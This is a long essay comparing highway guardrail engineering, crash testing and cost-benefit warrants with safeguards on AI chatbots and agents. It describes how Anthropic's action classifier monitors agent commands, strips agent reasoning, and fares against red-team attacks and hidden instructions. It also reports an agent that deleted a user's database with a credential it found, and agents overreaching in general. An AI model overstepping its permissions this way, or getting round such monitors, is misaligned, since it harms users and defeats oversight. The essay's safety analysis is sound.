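The newer end looks safer, but the evidence is weak. Chitturi and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, and the crashes happened on different roads and probably at different speeds. They could also identify the type of end in fewer than half of the guardrail-end crashes they found. An earlier Wisconsin evaluation, from 2008, found that turned-down ends had the worst record of any type in use there. The state's roads still had almost 4,000 of them in 2015, so a bad safeguard can remain in place for years after engineers know about it. Energy-absorbing ends have also had serious problems in the field.

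### The same order for AI products

The engineers' order can be applied to AI products, though the match is an inference and the examples are only illustrations.

| On the road | In an AI product |
|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | Give the agent no power to delete databases |
| Redesign it | Make every deletion reversible for a month |
| Move it | Keep powerful credentials out of files the agent can read |
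| Make it break away | Give a shopping agent a payment card with a $50 limit |
| Shield it | Block dangerous commands with a classifier, or have the model refuse |
| Mark it | Display a warning |

The PocketOS incident shows why removing a hazard comes first. If Crane's token could only have changed web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete his database, whatever it guessed. A classifier might have blocked the deletion, but only if it recognised the danger at that moment.

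Removing a hazard means giving up more in software than on a roadside, though. An abandoned concrete stub has no use, but people buy AI agents for their ability to run commands and send email. In November 2025, Character.AI removed a major feature when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. This protected teenagers from harmful conversations but also took away the ones they enjoyed or found useful. Makers will often have a good reason to keep a risky capability and shield people from the harm it can do.

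They then need to know whether the shield works. Road crews use water-filled plastic units that look much alike. FHWA explains that units with a suitable steel frame can redirect a car, while the others only guide traffic and a car will break through them. It supports labelling each unit to prevent confusion. Crane concluded that written instructions to an agent are only advice, so they are like the units without a frame.

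### How an action classifier handles a command

Anthropic illustrates auto mode's classifier with a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same program, some on the user's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the shared branches, picks out those that look old and prepares to delete them.

Auto mode first checks whether the action needs a classifier. Reading and searching files don't need one, because they change nothing. Neither do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them with version control. Users can add their own rules for routine commands, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

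The deletion does reach the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. It found that including both the explanations and the contents of files and pages made the classifier worse at catching agents that had overstepped. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

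The check then has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, the classifier examines the same information again, this time with reasoning. It compares the command with more than 20 blocking rules, looks for an exception and decides whether the user authorised the action. It has to judge what the command will do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier examines the script.

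Here it blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on his own computer. The agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try to get around the block.

Another blocking rule, which closely fits what happened at PocketOS, bars an agent whose login fails from searching through files for other credentials. The PocketOS agent was running in Cursor, not in Claude Code's auto mode, so the incident did not test the rule.

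The classifier is designed never to approve actions under a "hard deny". Anthropic includes sending code or secrets outside the user's systems, and companies can add other actions. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally returns to manual approval, but an unattended agent stops because there is nobody to ask.

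Deliberate attacks need more protection. A separate check looks for hidden instructions in the pages and files an agent reads and warns the agent about them. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic reports that changes made in response reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. These rates are weak evidence of how often the classifier misses ordinary mistakes, because the attacks were built to find its weaknesses.

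### The price of fewer false blocks

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full check:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first two columns come from the same real actions as the rates given earlier, and the third comes from 1,000 attempted leaks created for the test. The second stage eliminates about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it also releases more of the overreaching actions than the fast filter misses, an added risk Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

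That may still be the right choice. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmless actions in a session, each with the same, independent chance of being falsely blocked. At least one false block would be almost certain with the fast filter alone, while the chance is about one in three with the full check. A user who had to step in several times an hour would probably switch the safeguard off.

The harm from each false block also matters, just as the harm from hitting a guardrail does. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to one retry. If it ended the session instead, the same 0.4 percent rate would be a serious nuisance on long jobs. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a block. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure does not separate correct blocks from false ones.

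### Refusals that leave the user somewhere to go

When a chatbot refuses a question, it usually cannot find the user another way to get help, so the user has to find one. A tenant facing eviction gains little from being told only that the chatbot cannot give legal advice. A reply that also explains the notice and refers him to legal aid gives him a next step.

OpenAI changed its training in this direction with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned mainly to judge the request and then answer or refuse, which worked badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Under the new method, called "safe completions", training scores the answer. Unsafe answers lose points according to how dangerous they are, and safe answers gain points for being helpful. A refusal can also score well if it explains the limit and offers a safe alternative.

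OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were less severe. A crash cushion similarly makes a crash less severe. However, OpenAI ran these comparisons on its own models, and a good score for an answer does not show what the user did next.

That gap matters most in a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people a week. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, respond with care and direct people to crisis lines or someone they trusted.

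OpenAI tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91 percent of the responses met the company's standards, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on such questions, so the standard is uncertain. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the 9 percent failure rate does not apply to ordinary conversations. The tests also did not measure whether anyone called a crisis line or was safer afterwards.

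OpenAI added parental controls for teenagers in September 2025. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and may receive an alert if the company detects signs that their child is in acute distress. Unlike a refusal, an alert brings in another person. It can also do harm if the teenager is afraid of his parents, or if he learns to avoid the words that trigger it. OpenAI later began estimating users' ages and giving suspected minors a more restricted version. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, it wrongly blocks him from a whole set of topics until he proves his age.

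### Users who go around the safeguard

A company can count its refusals, but it usually cannot see what a person does afterwards. They might call a doctor, try a less careful chatbot or give up. The figures for programmers are better because Claude Code records how they change its settings.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for general programming tools that had nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks too.

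These users were avoiding requests for approval, not refusals, and some may have had good reasons, such as working on a test machine with nothing valuable on it. But the figures show that a safeguard which interrupts routine work can leave people with less protection than its designers intended. An impatient driver cannot switch off a guardrail, but a user blocked by a hard deny can leave auto mode, and then the classifier no longer checks the next command either.

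## Crash tests for hardware and for AI products

A guardrail can look sound and still let a car through, so American engineers test new roadside hardware by crashing vehicles into it. Their rules specify the vehicle, its speed, the angle of impact and what counts as a pass. AI developers also test their safeguards before release, but they have not agreed on a standard mistake to test against.

### From one page to 276

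The first crash-test rules, Highway Research Circular 482, came out in 1962 and filled one page. They covered only guardrails and similar barriers, and Ross says engineers judged the results mainly subjectively. Three reports from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program then expanded the rules. Report 153 (1974) added crash cushions and breakaway supports, and limited how sharply a barrier could slow or jolt the vehicle. Report 230 (1980) replaced those limits with a simple model of what happens to a person inside. Report 350 (1993) introduced test levels and added a pickup truck as a test vehicle, after Congress told the Department of Transportation in 1991 to make hardware work for vans, pickups and four-wheel drives.

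The current rules are in AASHTO's *Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware* (MASH, 2016), which is 276 pages long according to *Revolution Requires Evolution* (Bligh, 2025). Bligh manages the roadside safety programme at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI).

MASH crash tests are meant to represent the "worst practical conditions". In tests of barriers for fast roads, a vehicle hits the barrier at 62 mph and 25 degrees. Iowa's transportation department says that each figure is near the 85th percentile of real run-off-road crashes, and AASHTO estimates that only 7 percent of crashes are more severe than this combination of speed and angle. Only 2 percent of passenger vehicles weigh less than the small test car. Testers also aim the vehicle at the spot on the barrier where a failure is most likely.

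A rail that could survive every possible crash would cost too much to install along thousands of miles of road. AASHTO accepts this and calls the choice of test conditions largely "a policy decision" about how much safety to provide and at what cost.

Testers hit breakaway sign supports with a small car at 19 mph as well as at higher speeds. The slow test can be harder to pass, because a slow, light car may not have enough energy to release the post.

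### How hard the vehicle hits

Engineers measure the severity of an impact by the energy of the vehicle's motion towards the barrier:

impact severity = ½ m (v sin θ)²

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed and θ the angle at which it hits the rail. The standard pickup has a mass of 2,270 kg. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and 25 degrees, it moves towards the rail at about 11.7 metres per second. The severity is therefore ½ × 2,270 × 11.7², or about 156 kilojoules (kJ) using the unrounded speed.

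MASH has six test levels for barriers and three for other hardware. The table applies the formula to the heaviest vehicle at each level.

| Level | Heaviest test vehicle | Speed and angle | Impact severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pickup, 5,000 lb | 31 mph, 25° | 39 kJ |
| 2 | Pickup, 5,000 lb | 44 mph, 25° | 77 kJ |
| 3 | Pickup, 5,000 lb | 62 mph, 25° | 156 kJ |
| 4 | Single-unit truck, 22,000 lb | 56 mph, 15° | 209 kJ |
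| 5 | Tractor with van trailer, 79,300 lb | 50 mph, 15° | 595 kJ |
| 6 | Tractor with tank trailer, 79,300 lb | 50 mph, 15° | 595 kJ |

Every level also includes a 2,420-pound car, because a rail stiff enough for a truck may be too harsh for a small car, or too high to catch it. Agencies generally put low-level hardware on slow or quiet roads and high-level hardware on freeways. The last two levels have the same severity but use different trailers, so more than energy matters in a test.

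### What counts as a pass

After each crash, the testers check whether the hardware worked as intended, whether the risk to the people inside was tolerable, and where the vehicle went afterwards. A rail that holds a car but flips it over fails the second check, and one that throws the car back across the traffic may fail the third.

To answer the second question, engineers use the flail-space model from Report 230, which treats the occupant as a loose weight with no seat belt. When the car slows, the weight keeps moving until it hits the inside of the car. The model gives the speed of that impact, called the occupant impact velocity. It then assumes the occupant stays against the interior and slows with the car, and gives the strongest deceleration during this stage, called the ridedown acceleration.

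Suppose a car slows steadily from speed v to a stop over a distance d, and the occupant has a smaller free space s in front of him. He hits the interior at:

occupant impact velocity = v √(s/d)

If a car stops from 62 mph in 20 feet, an occupant with 0.6 metres of free space in front of them hits the dashboard at about 8.7 metres per second. If the car stops in 2 feet, the occupant hits it at almost the full 62 mph. MASH usually limits this impact velocity to 12.0 metres per second, or 27 mph, so the car in this example would need at least 10 or 11 feet to stop. MASH also limits ridedown acceleration to about 20 times the acceleration due to gravity.

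The velocity limit for breakaway poles is 5.0 metres per second. This is stricter than the limit for guardrails because manufacturers can already build poles that meet it without much extra cost, not because people who hit signposts are more fragile. AASHTO calls this approach the "state-of-the-possible".

Ross considers the flail-space model at best an indicator of risk, because it ignores seat belts, airbags, cabin strength and occupant size. Test rules abroad combine a version of the model with the Acceleration Severity Index, which the National Academies describe as a single score based on the car's average acceleration in three directions over 50 milliseconds. American researchers once used the index but dropped it decades ago.

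### What the tests leave out

Test vehicles travel in the direction they are pointing, but a real driver who swerves or brakes hard may hit the rail sideways or while spinning. Ross wrote in the 1990s that this happened in a significant share of crashes with safety hardware, but he doubted that testers could repeat such impacts reliably. Iowa DOT's 2025 guidance still says that crash tests do not account for spinning or sliding vehicles. MASH does not cover motorcycles either.

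AASHTO warns that site differences such as a kerb, a slope or soft soil can make approved hardware fail, as can a weaker batch of steel. It calls crash testing "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for good performance, and some hardware that passed has later failed on real roads.

MASH crash tests do not cover every vehicle between the small car and the pickup. They rest on the assumption that a barrier that works for both will also work for the vehicles in between. AASHTO says this assumption has proved reasonable for most hardware, but recent tests with electric cars are an exception.

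In September 2023 the Midwest Roadside Safety Facility, a University of Nebraska laboratory, crashed a Tesla Model 3 into a standard W-beam guardrail. The car lifted the rail, slid underneath and stopped behind it, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles*. In October an electric Rivian pickup weighing more than 7,000 pounds tore through the same kind of rail and barely slowed. At the standard speed and angle, the Rivian's impact severity is about 219 kJ, which is 40 percent higher than the test pickup's and slightly higher than the level 4 truck's. Cody Stolle, who leads the tests, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Independent that the system was not made for vehicles over 5,000 pounds.

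The Tesla result is harder to explain by weight. On 18 June 2024, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI) crashed the car into a thrie-beam guardrail, whose rail is deeper, stronger and 5 inches closer to the ground. The car weighed 3,897 pounds, which gives a severity of about 122 kJ, well below the standard pickup's 156 kJ. The rail still broke and let the car through, according to *TTI Advances Research on EV Safety and Roadway Infrastructure* (2024). In nearly 40 years, Bligh had never seen a thrie-beam rail rupture, even in tests with a truck and a bus.

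Bligh suggests several reasons. Batteries under the floor lower the car's centre of gravity, and a low, sloping nose can slip under a rail. Without an engine behind the front panels, the rail can also cut deeper into the car and tear. These explanations are plausible, but the two tests cannot show which of them apply. The standard guardrail tests include no mid-size sedan, electric or petrol, so crashing a petrol car of similar weight and shape would help show whether the electric design is the cause. Bligh called for more research rather than panic, and TTI will carry out a study funded by several states.

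The shape of a car's nose turned out to matter, although weight and speed had seemed to cover the important differences between cars. An AI developer who tests a safeguard only with complete beginners and experts could make a similar mistake by assuming that the results cover everyone in between. Someone who knows a little law may trust a wrong answer that a beginner would take to legal aid and a lawyer would recognise as wrong.

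### Who runs the tests

AASHTO publishes MASH and has a joint agreement with FHWA on how agencies should adopt it. Iowa relies on the Nebraska laboratory and TTI to test designs that no company owns, while manufacturers generally take their own products to other laboratories. In the 1990s, FHWA reviewed each device's design and crash results before states used it on federally aided roads, and Ross says the states relied heavily on FHWA's judgement. Under MASH, the agency that runs the road decides where to use approved hardware.

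The roles are not perfectly separate, since TTI both designs and tests safety hardware. But a manufacturer can't invent an easier crash test for its own guardrail and call the result a MASH pass.

AI companies often write and run their own tests and decide what counts as passing. Anthropic did all three when it measured auto mode's classifier, and OpenAI wrote the standards for its responses to suicidal users. These tests are still informative, but different companies' results can be compared only if they use the same cases and the same definition of failure.

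### A standard for chatbots

In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate, one attempt at a common test. Its first version gave a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, and specialised advice in fields such as medicine and law. Other models checked whether each reply broke the benchmark's rules. The chatbot then received one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

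A chatbot earns a grade of Good if it breaks the rules about as often as a set of reference models. Like MASH's limit for breakaway poles, this standard depends on what developers can already achieve. A chatbot could therefore earn a Good while giving many harmful answers, if the reference models gave just as many. The requirement for Excellent is fixed at fewer than one bad reply in 1,000.

Demonstrating such a low rate takes many trials. If a chatbot gives a bad reply once in 1,000 prompts, a tester who tries 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. The tester would need about 3,000 clean replies in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Highway engineers can run just one or a few crashes for each condition because steel behaves much more consistently than a chatbot.

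AILuminate also has no standard user error comparable to the standard crash that highway engineers test. The engineers took the speed and angle of that crash from records of real crashes, and they can estimate how many crashes are worse. A set of written prompts does not show how often users make each mistake, so nobody can say whether it covers 93 percent of mistakes or 30 percent. Many of the prompts are also written as if by users who want something harmful. Readers can therefore infer little from a good grade about the risk to a tenant who trusts a wrong deadline, and nothing about the risk of an agent deleting the wrong invoices.

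A better set of tests would start with records of real mistakes, a small example being the 52 cases of overreach that Anthropic used for its classifier. The records would also help set test levels, since a product that suggests recipes does not need to pass the same test as an agent with access to a payroll. For agents, the levels could depend on how much the agent can change and whether anyone can undo it, although no formula combines these two factors as neatly as one combines speed and mass.

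Even a well-chosen benchmark tests only part of the system, and the part it leaves out is often the user. Kroll and colleagues warn about benchmark scores in much the same way that AASHTO warns about crash tests.

### Good answers, poor results

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that part in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They collected their data between August and October 2024, and MLCommons was a partner in the work, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

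Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to act as though they were facing the problem at home. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

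When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they did very well at naming conditions. They did much worse with people using them:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

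The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants using them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

The first drop in the table happened partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

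The second drop happened between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Part of the drop occurred because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a correct condition.

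The participants were acting, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well. The models are also more than two years old. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current chatbots would perform. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether the people using them would do any better. Their main finding is that testing the model alone badly overestimated how well people would do with it.

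A trial with 68 medical students had a much better result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5 percent of students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis, compared with 32.4 percent of those without one. The students' medical knowledge may have helped them describe a case and judge the model's suggestions. But training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Bean and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a model did not improve doctors' reasoning.

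### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people takes time, and a developer may release a new model before the results are ready. Bean and colleagues therefore tried a faster method, in which a second model simulated the patient in conversations with the model being tested.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less than real people did. Each combination of scenario and model had ten simulated conversations, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did. The simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, so a developer could not have used them even to predict which scenarios would cause trouble.

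Highway engineers have more experience with this problem. They use computer models to develop hardware, but AASHTO considers it premature to replace crash tests with simulations, partly because outsiders can't judge a simulation without examining its inputs in detail. The steel and soil that these engineers simulate are far easier to predict than a worried patient.

Some newer tests give chatbots fixed medical cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases, each under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 replies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended care that was too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at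 home.

According to the Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use because ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations with follow-up questions. That is a fair reason not to treat the 52 percent as a rate for ordinary users, but it is not evidence that they do better. In Bean's study, people who talked with the models did worse than the models did when given complete cases.

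*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has turned a patient's vague worry into a clear description, although doctors do much of their work before that point. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper therefore proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency when facts are missing and leaves a useful summary for a clinician.

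These checks could be part of a standard test, but they measure only the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers have to observe patients to find out whether they go to hospital when they should. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA, told the Advisory Board that companies should run controlled trials before releasing tools that make life-affecting decisions. Running a trial for every update would be impractical, so a company might reserve trials for new products and major changes, and use a fixed set of cases to check that other updates haven't made anything worse.

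### Drivers do not look for the gap

A crash test can be used to forecast how a rail will perform on the road because drivers do not search for its weak points. If only 7 percent of crashes are more severe than the test, a rail that passes should face a crash worse than the test about 7 percent of the time. Someone who wanted to break through the rail would choose one of those more severe crashes every time.

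An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a safeguard misses 5 percent of dangerous requests. A user who makes one dangerous mistake has a one in 20 chance of getting past it. An attacker who tries 50 different requests, each with the same independent chance, has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker could do better by learning from each refusal, and could then share the successful request with others.

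Highway agencies treat the two problems separately. MASH excludes security barriers, which are designed to stop a vehicle with little regard for the people inside, and refers their makers to standards from bodies such as the State Department. Passing MASH is therefore no evidence that hardware will work as a security barrier.

AI products often have to use the same safeguard against mistakes and attacks. A classifier that stops an agent from leaking a customer's records has to work whether the agent misunderstood its user or followed hidden instructions on a web page. The developer can still test and report mistakes and attacks separately, as Anthropic did. Its classifier missed a smaller share of Apollo Research's attacks than of the real cases of overreach, but that does not make it safer against attackers, because the next attacker can start from the attacks that worked.

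Some ordinary users test a safeguard much as an attacker would, without meaning to harm anyone. A man who wants medication advice may reword his question three times after a chatbot refuses. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss the answer he eventually gets.

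## Cost-benefit warrants: deciding which safeguards to build

A crash test shows whether a guardrail works, but not where to put one. No highway agency can afford to line every metre of road with guardrails, and it shouldn't do so even if it had the money, because vehicles can crash into the guardrails themselves. To choose locations, agencies use warrants, which are stated conditions under which designers should install a safety feature.

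### From charts to software

Engineers had no comprehensive guidelines on where to put guardrails until the 1960s, according to Ross. J. C. Glennon and colleagues then developed embankment warrants that engineers were still using in the 1990s. A designer plots an embankment's height and steepness on a chart. If the point falls on one side of a curve, driving down the embankment would probably do more harm than hitting a guardrail, so the designer should install one.

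The chart is quick to use because it compares only the two severities. It leaves out traffic and cost, so it gives the same answer for a quiet farm road and a freeway. AASHTO's 1977 barrier guide added a way to weigh costs, and FHWA later took the same approach to clear zones. In 1990, FHWA stopped requiring a formal design exception for a narrower clear zone because it had decided that no single width suited the whole country. Its guidance, *Clear Zone and Horizontal Clearance*, recommends choosing the width from crash history and a cost-effectiveness analysis.

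Such an analysis can involve tens of thousands of calculations for one stretch of road. AASHTO therefore distributed a computer program, the Roadside Safety Analysis Program (RSAP), with the 2002 edition of its design guide. *Roadside Safety Analysis Program (RSAP) Update* (Ray, Carrigan and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version with new software and data.

### How the program prices a roadside

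The program estimates what crashes will cost society each year under each design:

yearly crash cost = encroachments per year × chance that an encroachment becomes a crash × average cost of a crash

The average crash cost has to cover every severity, from a dented door to a death. Engineers multiply the share of crashes at each severity by the cost of a crash of that severity, then add the results.

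The program estimates the chance of a crash using paths that researchers reconstructed from real crashes in which vehicles left the road. RoadSafe LLC's *Engineer's Manual RSAP* (2012) explains that the program lays each path over the proposed roadside and checks what the vehicle would hit. If a car breaks through a guardrail and hits a tree, the program counts both impacts.

It then compares the saving with what the agency would spend:

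benefit-cost ratio = yearly crash cost saved ÷ extra yearly cost to the agency

The agency's cost includes design, construction, maintenance and repairs. A benefit-cost ratio above 1 means the improvement saves more than it costs. An agency with more good projects than money has to require a higher ratio.

### Some trees and a gentle bank

On a hypothetical stretch of road, one vehicle every five years (0.2 a year) runs off towards a stand of trees. Thirty percent of these vehicles hit the trees, at an average cost of $600,000 per crash. The yearly crash cost is 0.2 × 0.3 × $600,000, or $36,000.

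A guardrail would stand closer to the road, so 50 percent of the straying vehicles would hit it, at an average of $60,000 a crash. That comes to 0.2 × 0.5 × $60,000, or $6,000 a year. Suppose the rail costs $65,000 to install and lasts 20 years. At 4 percent interest that is about $4,800 a year, and upkeep and repairs bring it to $6,000. The benefit-cost ratio is:

($36,000 − $6,000) ÷ $6,000 = 5

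If the roadside had a gentle bank instead of trees, the average crash there would cost $80,000. Without a rail, the yearly crash cost would be 0.2 × 0.3 × $80,000, or $4,800. The rail would raise it to $6,000, so the agency would be paying $6,000 a year for a rail that increased crash costs. Crashes into the rail would be less severe than crashes on the bank, but more cars would hit the rail.

Heavier traffic would not justify a rail at the bank. Crash costs with and without the rail both rise in proportion to the number of vehicles that leave the road, so the rail would do more harm on a busier road. At the trees, whether the rail is worth its price depends on traffic. The rail saves $150,000 for each vehicle that leaves the road there, so it pays for itself if that happens at least once every 25 years.

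Choosing the option with the highest ratio can be a mistake. Suppose reflectors on the trees would cost $100 a year and save $1,000. Their ratio of 10 is twice the guardrail's, but they would leave $35,000 of crash costs in place. Engineers therefore compare each option with the next cheaper one. Going from reflectors to the rail costs another $5,900 and saves another $29,000, a ratio of 4.9, so the rail is still worth building.

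### Where the numbers come from

RSAP's encroachment rates come from a survey of tyre tracks in Canada. From July to October 1978, teams drove 59 stretches of road in five provinces about once a week, looking for tracks and for objects that cars had hit. They recorded 1,949 encroachments, but they missed most of the cars that stayed on the shoulder and did not count in winter. The original researcher also divided the roads into segments partly by where the encroachments clustered, which exaggerated the differences between segments.

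RoadSafe reanalysed the data and produced these rates for straight, flat roads with a 65 mph limit. They cover both sides of the road and, on divided highways, the median.

| Vehicles a day | Two-lane road, encroachments per mile per year | Four-lane divided highway, encroachments per mile per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 15,000 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

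By these figures, 800 feet of one side of a two-lane road with 5,000 vehicles a day would have about 0.2 encroachments, as in the example. But the table implies that a two-lane road with 15,000 vehicles a day has fewer encroachments than one with 1,000, which is hard to believe. The two-lane data stopped at about 13,000 vehicles a day, and the dip probably comes more from the curve RoadSafe fitted than from how people drive. The newer database of more than 100,000 encroachments should allow better estimates.

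Estimates of crash severity used to depend heavily on engineers' judgement. When a researcher compared an earlier version of RSAP with guardrail crashes in Kansas, the average crash cost it estimated was a little over twice the real one, partly because it left out unreported crashes, most of which do little damage. In the studies that RoadSafe LLC collected, about 12 percent of utility pole crashes went unreported, compared with 77 percent of concrete barrier crashes on a busy urban freeway. If those unreported barrier crashes cost nothing, an engineer who used only police reports would estimate an average cost more than four times the real one.

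The current version starts with police reports, adds an estimate of unreported crashes, and expresses the average cost of a crash as a fraction of the cost of a fatal one. At 65 mph, the fraction is 0.032 for a tree and 0.0047 for a W-beam guardrail, before adding cases in which a car breaks through the rail or rolls over.

To turn these fractions into dollars, engineers need a price for a death. If they count only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, a death can cost less than an injury. In federal figures for 2000, a critical injury cost $1,096,161 and a death $977,208, so saving someone's life but leaving him critically injured would count as a loss.

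American agencies use the value of a statistical life instead. This is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. Economists infer such amounts largely by comparing wages for jobs with different death rates.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). Its first value, in 1993, was $2.5 million (*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, 2008). Inflation and rising incomes explain part of the increase, but the estimates are also uncertain. When the value was $9.1 million, the department told analysts to repeat their calculations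 with $5.2 million and $12.9 million (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, 2013). The same proportions today would give a range of about $8 million to $20 million.

With the current value and RoadSafe's severities, a tree crash costs about $454,000 and a guardrail crash about $67,000. Replacing the invented costs with these lowers the ratio for the trees from 5 to 3.4.

An agency can test how much such errors matter. Halving the encroachment rate cuts the ratio from 5 to 2.5, and halving the crash costs as well cuts it to 1.25. The ratio falls below 1, to about 0.7, only if the value of life is also at the low end of its range. The rail at the trees is therefore a fairly safe choice despite the poor data. The case against a rail at the gentle bank depends on how severe the crashes are, not on the encroachment rate or the value of life. If the average crash on the bank cost more than $100,000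 instead of $80,000, the rail would reduce harm.

### The same sum for an AI agent

A similar calculation works for safeguards on an AI agent, although the comparison is an inference and several of the inputs are invented. Suppose agents issue a million commands, 100 of which would destroy something. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused 13.6 percent and the classifier blocked 89 percent. At those rates, about 86 destructive commands would run with approval prompts alone and 11 with the classifier alone, a difference of about 75.

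Both safeguards also take up people's time. At the false-block rate of 0.4 percent that Anthropic measured, the classifier would stop about 4,000 harmless commands in a million. Suppose each false block takes two minutes of a programmer's time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. The total would be $8,000. Reading a million prompts at five seconds each would take nearly 1,400 hours and cost about $83,000 at the same hourly rate.

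The break-even loss is how much an average destructive command would have to cost for the safeguard to be worth using.

| Safeguard | Losses per million commands | Cost in time | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0 | |
| Prompts alone | 86 | $83,000 | $6,100, compared with nothing |
| Classifier alone | 11 | $8,000 | $90, compared with nothing |
| Both | 10 | $91,000 | $146,000, compared with the classifier alone |

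On these assumptions the classifier is both safer and cheaper than prompts, so it is the better choice whatever a loss costs. Adding prompts to the classifier prevents only about half a loss per million commands, and it is worthwhile only if the average loss exceeds $146,000.

This result depends on false blocks being cheap. If each one stopped an overnight job and cost $50, the classifier would cost about $117,000 more than prompts and would be justified only if the average loss exceeded about $1,500.

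The classifier may also do worse when users give vague instructions than it did with plainly dangerous commands. If it caught only 20 percent of the destructive commands and blocked 20 percent of the harmless ones, the break-even loss compared with prompts would be about $49,000. This calculation leaves out harmless commands that people refuse by mistake, which the experiment did not measure. It also leaves out the classifier's computing use, which Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for in August 2026.

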